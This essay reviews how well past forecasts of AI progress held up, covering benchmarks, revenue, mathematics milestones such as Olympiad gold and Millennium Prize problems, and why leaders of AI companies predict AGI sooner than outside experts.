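Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her count alone does not establish this. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. She found between two and four, depending on how one grades the doubtful cases, which is consistent with her estimate but also with a forecast that had no error. Her forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success, which she already considered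 clearly too conservative in early March, is better evidence that she underestimated the pace.

Cotra also chose tasks partly because she could describe them precisely, and she acknowledges that this favors AI. A program can practice a task with a clear goal much more easily than one where success is a matter of opinion. If AI does such tasks sooner than expected, it may not do other human work equally early.

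### Which questions produce which error?

Most of the forecasts above fit a rough pattern.

| Kind of question | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style benchmark | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Much too slow |
| Programming benchmark | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 33% before 2026 or soon after it began | Much too slow |
| Resistance to altered images | 70.4% by June 2022 | 66.6% | Slightly too fast |
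| Revenue | $17 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.5 billion | Too slow |
| Use at work | 4% of tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Slightly too slow |
| Organizing real events | Party likely in 2026, wedding unlikely | Party unclear and wedding far off by August | None clear yet |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by 2026 | None so far, in Todd's judgment | None |

Benchmark forecasts can underestimate progress by more than they can overestimate it. When AI scored 7% on MATH, a forecast of 12.7% could have been at most about 6 points too high, because the record score can't fall, but it could have been 87 points too low. People also tend to choose tests that AI is still bad at, because those are more interesting.

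Todd blames some of his own errors on expecting scores to rise by a constant number of points. At low scores, progress is often closer to doubling. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, doubling every six months would take it to 32% after another year and a half, whereas many people would add two points every six months and expect 10%. He also hedged between the faster rate of progress that had begun in 2024 and the slower rate before it, and the faster rate continued.

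Revenue has also grown exponentially, and forecasters have underestimated it for similar reasons. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's forecast for the same date, $110 billion including xAI, will almost certainly be too low as well. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its rapid AI progress, had the leading company earning less in September 2026 than Anthropic did. But forecasters can overcorrect. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and he thinks this may be too high.

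Forecasters can also overcorrect on benchmarks. Cotra felt she had underestimated benchmark progress in earlier years, and then she overestimated it in 2025. Steinhardt adjusted by about the right amount after 2022. Whether a benchmark forecast is too slow therefore depends partly on who made it and what they had recently gotten wrong, so moving every new forecast earlier by a fixed amount would be a mistake.

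Forecasts about the whole economy have been the most accurate, but they were also the easiest. Nearly everyone predicted little change by 2026, which is usually a safe prediction over one or two years. That prediction was also compatible with very fast growth in AI revenue, because $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US GDP. If AI revenue keeps multiplying, predicting little change will become much riskier within a few years.

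Politics and culture may be harder still to predict. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then reason in notes to themselves, then act as agents, but most of his predictions about politics and culture failed. Nardo argues that politics and culture increasingly determine how AI will develop, and that people who became known for extending technical trends have no comparable method for predicting them.

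LEAP's experts also expect economic effects to lag far behind AI's abilities. In June and July 2026, they forecast economic growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median for advanced economies was 5% a year, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. They gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. If they are right, a forecaster could expect AI to match people decades later than it does and still be wrong about growth by only a few percentage points.

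## Did anyone foresee how fast AI would advance in mathematics?

Mathematics is a more recent test of forecasters than Go, and a better one, because several groups made dated forecasts of the same events. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, nearly got a perfect score on a benchmark of very hard problems, and produced or helped produce proofs that settled two of the most famous open questions in mathematics. A minority of forecasters had considered the Olympiad result a serious possibility, and one survey's forecast of a year of benchmark progress was almost exactly right. Hardly anyone expected the famous questions to be settled by 2026.

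### Gold at the Olympiad

The Olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how AI would develop and looked for a near-term event they disagreed about. They chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal level by the 2025 contest. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

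Christiano mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problem on an exam, and gave that a 4% chance. He gave a gold medal a higher chance after looking at past exams, because four solutions out of six are enough in some years, some types of problem can be solved by brute calculation, and AI would have four contests in which to get an easy exam. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought gold was even more likely. The five easiest problems in 2015 included two in geometry that a program could solve by brute calculation, so a specialized system might have scored 35 points out of 42 with little general ability.

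On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model kept to the contestants' time limits, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

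The result favors Yudkowsky by only two to one, since he had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability, and at 16% he still thought it unlikely. Christiano said his own forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in. His 4% forecast also held up better than the 8%. Every model that reached gold in 2025 failed problem 6, usually the hardest, and the first perfect scores came in July 2026, as Ajeya Cotra notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

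The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave 2.3%. The experts' estimate was 3.7 times the superforecasters', a slightly larger ratio than on any of the tournament's three language and mathematics benchmarks.

Forecasters remained unsure until the result was announced. Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, had a market linked to Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It stood at 69% in July 2024, after a Google system had reached silver level, but had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, a week before OpenAI's announcement.

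Some forecasts that look relevant were about a different event. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. OpenAI's model reached gold nine months before that date, but it was not open-source, so its result does not show that the forecast was too slow. The question was still open in October 2025, when the estimate had moved later, to August 2026.

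### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Each has an answer that a computer can check and that is hard to guess. The best AI score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI reported 24% for its o3 model.

The o3 result came while the AI Digest was collecting forecasts for the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast from before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. The final median of all 421 respondents was 40%, and Epoch AI reports that the actual score was 40.7%.

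These respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later did about as well on the survey as a whole, so a belief in early AGI does not explain the group's success. Respondents had also just seen a 22-point jump, which made another 16-point gain easier to imagine.

LEAP's panelists were much further off, although they answered later. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Only 23% of LEAP's experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030. AI passed 32% before 2026 began and reached 94% in September 2026.

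### Famous open problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem of this kind, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

In 2025, LEAP asked experts about an easier milestone, when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave no more than 10%.

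On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this was possible. A group of 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

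OpenAI's own researchers were surprised. The model had been in training only since late August when, on 1 September, OpenAI set it to work on all six remaining Millennium problems after hearing rumors that someone had resolved two of them. The agents worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

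A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a simple estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the proof even more astonishing than the Navier-Stokes result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it while working with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes his account, in which he guided the search toward a setting where two ideas might work together and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

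The Riemann proof alone would have met LEAP's condition, since Claude clearly gave substantial help, but it would not have shown that AI could solve such a problem by itself. The Navier-Stokes result meets both standards, so it is better for scoring the AI Impacts forecast. There is some dispute about how independent that work was. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their sessions helped improve its models.

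Two other forecasts fit the event less well. As of June 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and had only 17 forecasters. In November 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), gave AI a 38% chance. That was a decent forecast of who would solve the next problem, but not of when, since someone could have answered 38% while expecting the solution in 2060.

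Some people instead predicted advances that didn't happen. Before 2025, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to 100k that by the end of 2025 his company would have an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

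The table leaves out forecasts whose conditions differ from those of the event. For forecasts stated only as probabilities, the last column shows the probability assigned to what happened.

| Event | Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky: at least 16% | 2021 | July 2025 | Too slow (about 1 in 6) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano: 8% | 2021 | July 2025 | Too slow (about 1 in 12) |
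| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Tournament's AI experts: 8.6% | 2022 | July 2025 | Too slow (about 1 in 12) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters: 2.3% | 2022 | July 2025 | Too slow (about 1 in 43) |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 40% | Around the start of 2025 | 40.7% | Under 1 point |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | August 2025 | 94% by September | At least 62 points too slow |
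| AI solves a famous open problem | AI Impacts survey: about 2054 | December 2024 | September 2026 | About 28 years too slow |
| AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium problem | LEAP's median expert: about 2037 (interpolated) | 2025 | September 2026 | About 11 years too slow |
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025 | McLau: 60% | By the end of 2024 | September 2026 | Over 8 months too fast |

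McLau's forecast was off by months, much closer than the researchers' forecast, which was off by decades. Counting only missed deadlines would rank the researchers higher, because McLau's forecast has already failed while their deadline of 2054 has yet to arrive.

### Did the people who came closest have better reasons?

Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress on open problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The forecast held up, but Schmidt often expects advances early. In April 2025 he said that people in the industry expected AI to replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen. Someone who makes many early forecasts will be right about whichever field moves fastest, so his mathematics forecast is weak evidence that he understood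 something about mathematics that others had missed.

The early Olympiad forecasters don't seem to have had a better model either. One commenter on Christiano's post gave gold a 30% chance, nearly twice Yudkowsky's figure. When asked why, they said they just had an intuition that the contest would be easier than most people thought. The former juror gave detailed reasons, but these were largely about special-purpose solvers for geometry and certain equations, and it was a general language model that won gold. Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast for Go similarly had the timing about right but the method wrong.

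The best-supported forecast came from the AI Digest survey, which covered only the year ahead. The table contains no good forecast made more than a year before the event.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Two of Todd's explanations for his own errors are that he hedged between trends and that he added a constant number of points. FrontierMath scores can be used to compare them. Suppose that at the end of 2025, with the score at 40.7%, a forecaster wanted to extend the past year's progress through 2026. They could measure that progress from the 2% of late 2024 or from o3's 24% a few weeks later. They could then add the same number of percentage points again, or multiply the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) by the same factor again. Odds are a more natural scale for high scores, which can't double.

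| Starting score | Forecast for end of 2026, adding points | Forecast for end of 2026, multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 79% | 96% |
| 24% (after o3) | 57% | 60% |

The starting point matters more than the scale. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time jump would have been more than 30 points too low, even with the better scale. One who treated it as part of the trend would have been nearly right, although AI reached 94% three months early. The right choice is obvious in hindsight, but a jump followed by a year of slower progress could also have been the start of a plateau.

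Neither mistake explains the forecasts for open problems, where there was no score to extrapolate. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly. He also thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The 94% score and the Navier-Stokes proof both came by the same month.

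Belief in such a gap was reasonable for most of the period. In 2025, a team of mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, equaled it for 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Early in 2026, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who follows AI closely, said on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that when he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were "almost always sort of nonsense". He found it odd that AI had not settled more conjectures of mild interest, though he thought this was perhaps beginning to happen.

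According to Cotra, by mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that passed formal checkers. Some of the work was original. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he was impressed by an AI disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. If proving new results takes an ability that solving exercises does not, AI acquired it at almost the same time as it mastered the exercises.

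The belief in a gap can't explain the Olympiad forecasts, since Olympiad problems are exercises. Another difficulty, which Christiano mentioned in 2022, was that companies had invested little in theorem proving because it had little economic value. Forecasters therefore had almost no trend to extend and had to guess whether a company would start trying hard. The same was true of Go before Google took an interest. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens (the units of text that a model produces) on Navier-Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars. Few people in 2022 would have assumed a budget like that in a forecast about pure mathematics.

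### Does it matter that computers can check proofs?

Mathematics suits AI partly because, as in Go, a computer can check whether an answer is right. A model can therefore practice on huge numbers of problems without waiting for a person to mark its work. Computers can't check a business plan or a history of the Cold War in this way. Automatic checking also helps new proofs gain acceptance faster. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper, and independent mathematicians reported the next day that several checking programs had verified it.

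Cotra's forecasts for 2026 fit this explanation. When she compared five areas in August, mathematics was the furthest ahead of her predictions, while organizing events and making videos were roughly on schedule. She had only two tasks in each area, so this is weak evidence at best.

Automatically checkable problems may have been important in training these models, but the models could then reason well without a checker correcting each line. OpenAI's Olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and its developers credited general training methods more than anything specific to the contest. The agents worked on the Navier-Stokes proof for 88 hours, and verifying it in Lean then took another 17.

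Lean does only part of what mathematicians do. It can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but experts must still check that this is the statement they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Ord thinks that mathematicians who fear becoming obsolete focus too narrowly on proving formal statements. Forecasts about the rest of their work remain largely untested.

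The ease of checking mathematics also doesn't excuse the forecasters, because it was well known. Lean existed well before 2022, and Christiano and the former juror both discussed which Olympiad problems a machine could solve mechanically. People knew that mathematics was unusually well suited to AI, and most of them still expected the milestones later than they came.

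## Do people inside AI companies expect AGI sooner than outsiders, and why?

Leaders of AI companies predict AGI much sooner than most outside experts do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it about twenty years before the median LEAP expert does. Company leaders make these predictions with some confidence, even though AI systems can surprise the people who build them. OpenAI's researchers, for example, did not expect their agents to solve a Millennium problem. The gap between ordinary staff and outside experts looks smaller, but nobody has measured it well. Knowledge of unreleased models can explain only a small part of the difference, because outsiders usually see those models within months. Differences in who chooses to work at AI companies probably explain more.

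### What company leaders say

| Speaker | Said in | Expected date | What should exist by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | Probably by January 2029 | AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" |
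| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Already here | AGI, with no definition |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | Already here | AGI, with no definition |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind |

Hassabis's forecast has changed quickly. In August 2025 he expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years, possibly toward the lower end. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”*, reports that he called AGI very likely within five years in April 2026, then predicted it in three to five years in June and two to three years in October. Using the midpoints of the first and last ranges, his predicted date moved almost four years earlier in 14 months. The exact sequence of his forecasts is uncertain because some outlets reported longer windows from his speeches early in 2026, as Kanchwala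 (2026) notes in *'It's Soon'*.

He defines AGI demandingly, and has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Brockman and Huang made their claims after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a test or a threshold.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey expected AGI in 2050 and gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, ten years after the end of Hassabis's range.

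### Do ordinary staff agree with their leaders?

LEAP's organizers compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists in pairs on each question. They found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that industry professionals were no more optimistic about AI progress than the others. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the other 56 would have diluted any unusual views those 20 held.

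Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, recruited 27 research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply leading AI models. From October 2025 to February 2026, they and several other groups of participants estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The AI specialists also thought it the least likely of the three scenarios. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each one. For example, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

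The industry staff don't seem to expect AGI in two or three years, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Karger and colleagues combined the industry staff with 25 policy specialists in most of their results. The rapid scenario also includes robots that can help in any home or factory, so a respondent could expect AGI by 2030 and still consider that scenario unlikely.

Interviews suggest a larger divide. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked about AI that could do AI research, which many people see as the last step before AGI. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements, while the academics were more likely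 to see major obstacles. The former company researchers were split.

These were small groups, and Field and colleagues did not choose them at random. Of the 182 people they invited, those with strong opinions about self-improving AI may have been the most willing to talk. There were also exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher thought AI would take over research gradually, with no sudden breakthrough.

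Older data compare AGI specialists with other AI researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began in 2012. Among people who had attended AGI conferences, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, compared with 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The two groups mostly agreed about how soon such machines might come, with median dates for a 10% chance of 2022 and 2024.

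AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found a similar pattern in public statements made since 2000. The most optimistic AGI researchers predicted AGI about five years earlier than the most optimistic researchers in other areas of AI. Among the least optimistic in each group, the gap was at least sixty years.

### What 76% of AI researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that people often cite against the companies. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

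The question was about a method, not a date. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more breakthrough, and expects that breakthrough next year, could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Hassabis about the timing. A researcher who expects AGI in 2100 could give the same answer. Companies also do more than scale up what they have, since they employ thousands of people to invent new methods. The result does count against the argument that AGI is near because more computing power alone will be enough.

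The survey also provides little evidence about the gap between insiders and outsiders. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The 24% who did not choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" outnumber the corporate respondents, so every corporate respondent could have disagreed with the majority, but they could just as easily have answered like everyone else.

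At least one prominent insider, Yann LeCun, agreed with the majority. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts this with Altman's and Amodei's optimism. LeCun had no obvious commercial reason to say it, since it made his company's main AI products sound less promising. But like the AAAI respondents, he was rejecting a method and did not say when AGI would arrive.

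### Do insiders know something?

People at AI companies use new models before anyone else. If this is why they expect AGI soon, outsiders should come to agree once they use the same models.

Outsiders seldom wait long to learn of AI companies' advances. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first victory over a professional quiet for about three months, and OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof within days of finding it. A six-month lead helps someone forecast next year's benchmark scores, but it is small compared with a twenty-year disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

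By spring 2026, LEAP's experts had access to far better models than any Altman or Amodei could have seen in January 2025, but their median forecast was still 2050. The panel may have updated too slowly, as it did on several benchmarks. But in that case, the two sides disagree mainly because they interpret the same evidence differently, rather than because the companies have secret information.

Insiders also know things that a new product doesn't reveal, such as which experiments worked and how much their company plans to spend. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that insiders' main advantage was firsthand experience of the pace of progress. The researcher said they remember the arguments for why progress would soon stall, and that "they just turned out to be false". This is a good reason to distrust such arguments, but outsiders can also compare old predictions with what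 happened.

Todd and 80,000 Hours both judge that company leaders have recently been closer to the truth than most other groups, though somewhat too optimistic. This is some evidence that insiders know more, since people with better information should be better at predicting the near future. But expecting AGI soon is not by itself evidence of better knowledge, because Epoch AI found no clear difference in accuracy between people who expect AGI early and those who expect it late.

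Private information would also explain why an insider's forecast changes. Over 14 months, Hassabis moved his AGI forecast several years closer while he was watching new systems develop. But AI also made remarkable public progress in that time, especially in mathematics, so he may have been reacting to what everyone could see.

Insiders' lead could grow if companies don't release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. Companies might keep them because rivals could use a released model to catch up, and because computing power is scarce. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to spend that computing on customers.

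Other interviewees thought companies would have to release their best products to show investors growing revenue. If companies do start keeping models secret for years, insiders' forecasts will deserve more weight than they do now.

### Do believers join AI companies?

A gap can also appear between insiders and outsiders who have the same information. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed researchers have median dates for AGI spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, and the quarter with the earliest dates take jobs at AI companies. The middle forecast would then be 2035 inside the companies and 2055 outside them.

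| Group | Researchers | Range of dates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 2030–2070 | 2050 |
| Those who join AI companies | 250 | 2030–2040 | 2035 |
| Those who do not | 750 | 2040–2070 | 2055 |

The two groups are twenty years apart, although both have the same information. If the best estimate is the median of all 1,000, the insiders are 15 years too early and the outsiders 5 years too late. When a small group separates from a large one, most of the bias ends up in the small group, and AI Impacts makes the same point about AGI researchers.

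There is good reason to think that people who already expect rapid AI progress are somewhat more likely to join AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Barfield that researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company investing heavily in them. Company researchers also told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading labs. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published his story of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, so he can't have based it on what he saw there.

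People with the same enthusiasm but no inside access also give early dates, as we would expect if selection is important. The futurists in AI Impacts' collection were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, which suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The Metaculus definition has four parts, including some ability with robots. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a particular interest in AI, gave the same kind of AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030.

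These outsiders' forecasts are much closer to those of the company leaders than to that of LEAP's median expert. Some of them may expect AGI early because they follow the public evidence more closely, so it is hard to tell how much the group is selected for enthusiasm and how much for knowledge. They reached their early dates without seeing any company's unreleased models.

A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money, and that people in China regarded an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) as impossible or years away. This hints that expectations may differ when companies attract a different kind of person. Staff at Chinese companies also see unreleased models, so if this secondhand account is right, access alone doesn't make people expect AGI soon.

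Selection, meaning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies, can explain why insiders started out with early dates, but not why one person's forecast changes. Hassabis already expected AGI when he said in August 2025 that it was five to ten years away, so selection can't explain any change in his forecast since then.

### Do insiders gain by predicting AGI soon?

An AI company that persuades people AGI is close can raise more money, hire better staff and get more attention. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made big investments and "they have to pay off". O'Donovan and colleagues argue for skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. They add that, in past studies, the people closest to a technology were usually less certain about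 it than people one step removed. If AI is similar, the researchers who train models should be less certain than the executives who present them to investors.

If the need to raise money leads insiders to give earlier dates, the earliest should come from the people who need it most, and insiders should give later dates when they speak anonymously or no longer have a stake. The leaders' statements in 2025 fit this. Altman and Amodei depended on outside investors and named dates before 2030, while Hassabis, whose lab belongs to Google, said five to ten years. But this compares only three people, and Hassabis has since moved to a similar range with no change in who pays for his lab. He also has other financial interests, including Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻.

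The other tests count against incentives as the main cause. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and most of the company researchers still described a clear path to AI that does AI research. The gap between AGI specialists and other AI researchers also predates the AI investment boom. It was already ten years in the survey Müller and Bostrom began in 2012, when there were no huge funding rounds to justify or unreleased chatbots to learn from.

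Kokotajlo's case is stronger evidence of sincerity. He risked his OpenAI equity so that he could criticize the company after leaving, and he later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so money from the company can't explain that forecast. But he had expected rapid progress before he joined, so we can't tell from his case whether he learned anything at OpenAI that would change an outsider's mind. Field and colleagues interviewed four former company researchers, who had mixed views. This is too little evidence to show whether people usually become more skeptical after they leave.

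Warnings are harder to interpret. Kersting thinks a company's warnings that its product may be dangerous can be a form of advertising, even though they seem to go against its interests. A leader who says AI is too dangerous for anyone else to handle also implies that it is very powerful and that the world needs the leader's company. Hassabis warned in October 2026 that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards. That same month he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

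When an AI company's leader calls for a slowdown, the call is better evidence of sincerity if the company would lose by it. A call for limits that would delay the company's next model is hard to see as a sales pitch, whereas limits that mainly held back smaller rivals could be good for its business. Even a sincere leader could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

Outsiders have incentives too. One professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticize an idea risk looking uninformed. A PhD student said that raising the possibility of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics feared for their funding. If these pressures are common, some academics expect AGI sooner than they admit, which accounts for part of the measured gap between them and insiders.

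### Are they talking about the same thing?

Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as AGI. Brockman thinks it already exists, while Hassabis, who also sees unreleased models, thinks it is two to three years away. Brockman probably has a lower standard. Averaging their answers into an "insider forecast" would combine dates for two different milestones.

The gap between insiders and outsiders nearly disappears in the surveys by LEAP and by Karger and colleagues, where industry staff and other experts read identical descriptions of future AI. This is what we would expect if the gap came from people defining AGI differently. But the surveys included few people from the leading companies and didn't report results for those companies' leaders separately, so the agreement may only mean that most industry staff don't share the leaders' views.

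Hassabis's definition also makes the gap harder to explain. His AGI would have to be able to derive general relativity from the physics of 1911, which almost no professional could do, whereas LEAP's only has to outperform most top professionals at their usual work. LEAP's extra conditions, such as commercial availability, could account for several years of the gap, but hardly for twenty.

The leaders still differ from the panel in forecasts about jobs, which don't use the word AGI. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the previous trend continued. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei was describing something that might happen, while the experts were giving their best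 guess. But an expert who thought Amodei's outcome was likely would probably not have predicted growth.

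## Have the dated predictions of insiders come true?

The best-known dated predictions by insiders have mostly come true late or not at all. Insiders who predicted what AI would do with software were usually months too early, while Elon Musk was years too early about self-driving cars. Over the past two years, most outsiders expected too little progress, so company leaders look good in some comparisons. The leaders may have known more, or they may always predict early and AI has happened to advance quickly.

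### Eight predictions whose dates have passed

Two public collections grade forecasts of this kind. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what its operators consider the loudest predictions about AI. The other is *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series by jessicata on the forum LessWrong. The table includes the predictions from both collections that had a deadline before December 2026 and came from people who worked at a leading AI company or had recently left one. It also includes Musk's forecast about cars because skeptics often cite it.

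| Who | Said in | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | Software matched specialists on some narrow tasks | Too fast |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Teslas will be fully autonomous | 2020 | A small taxi service began in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars | Too fast by over 4 years |
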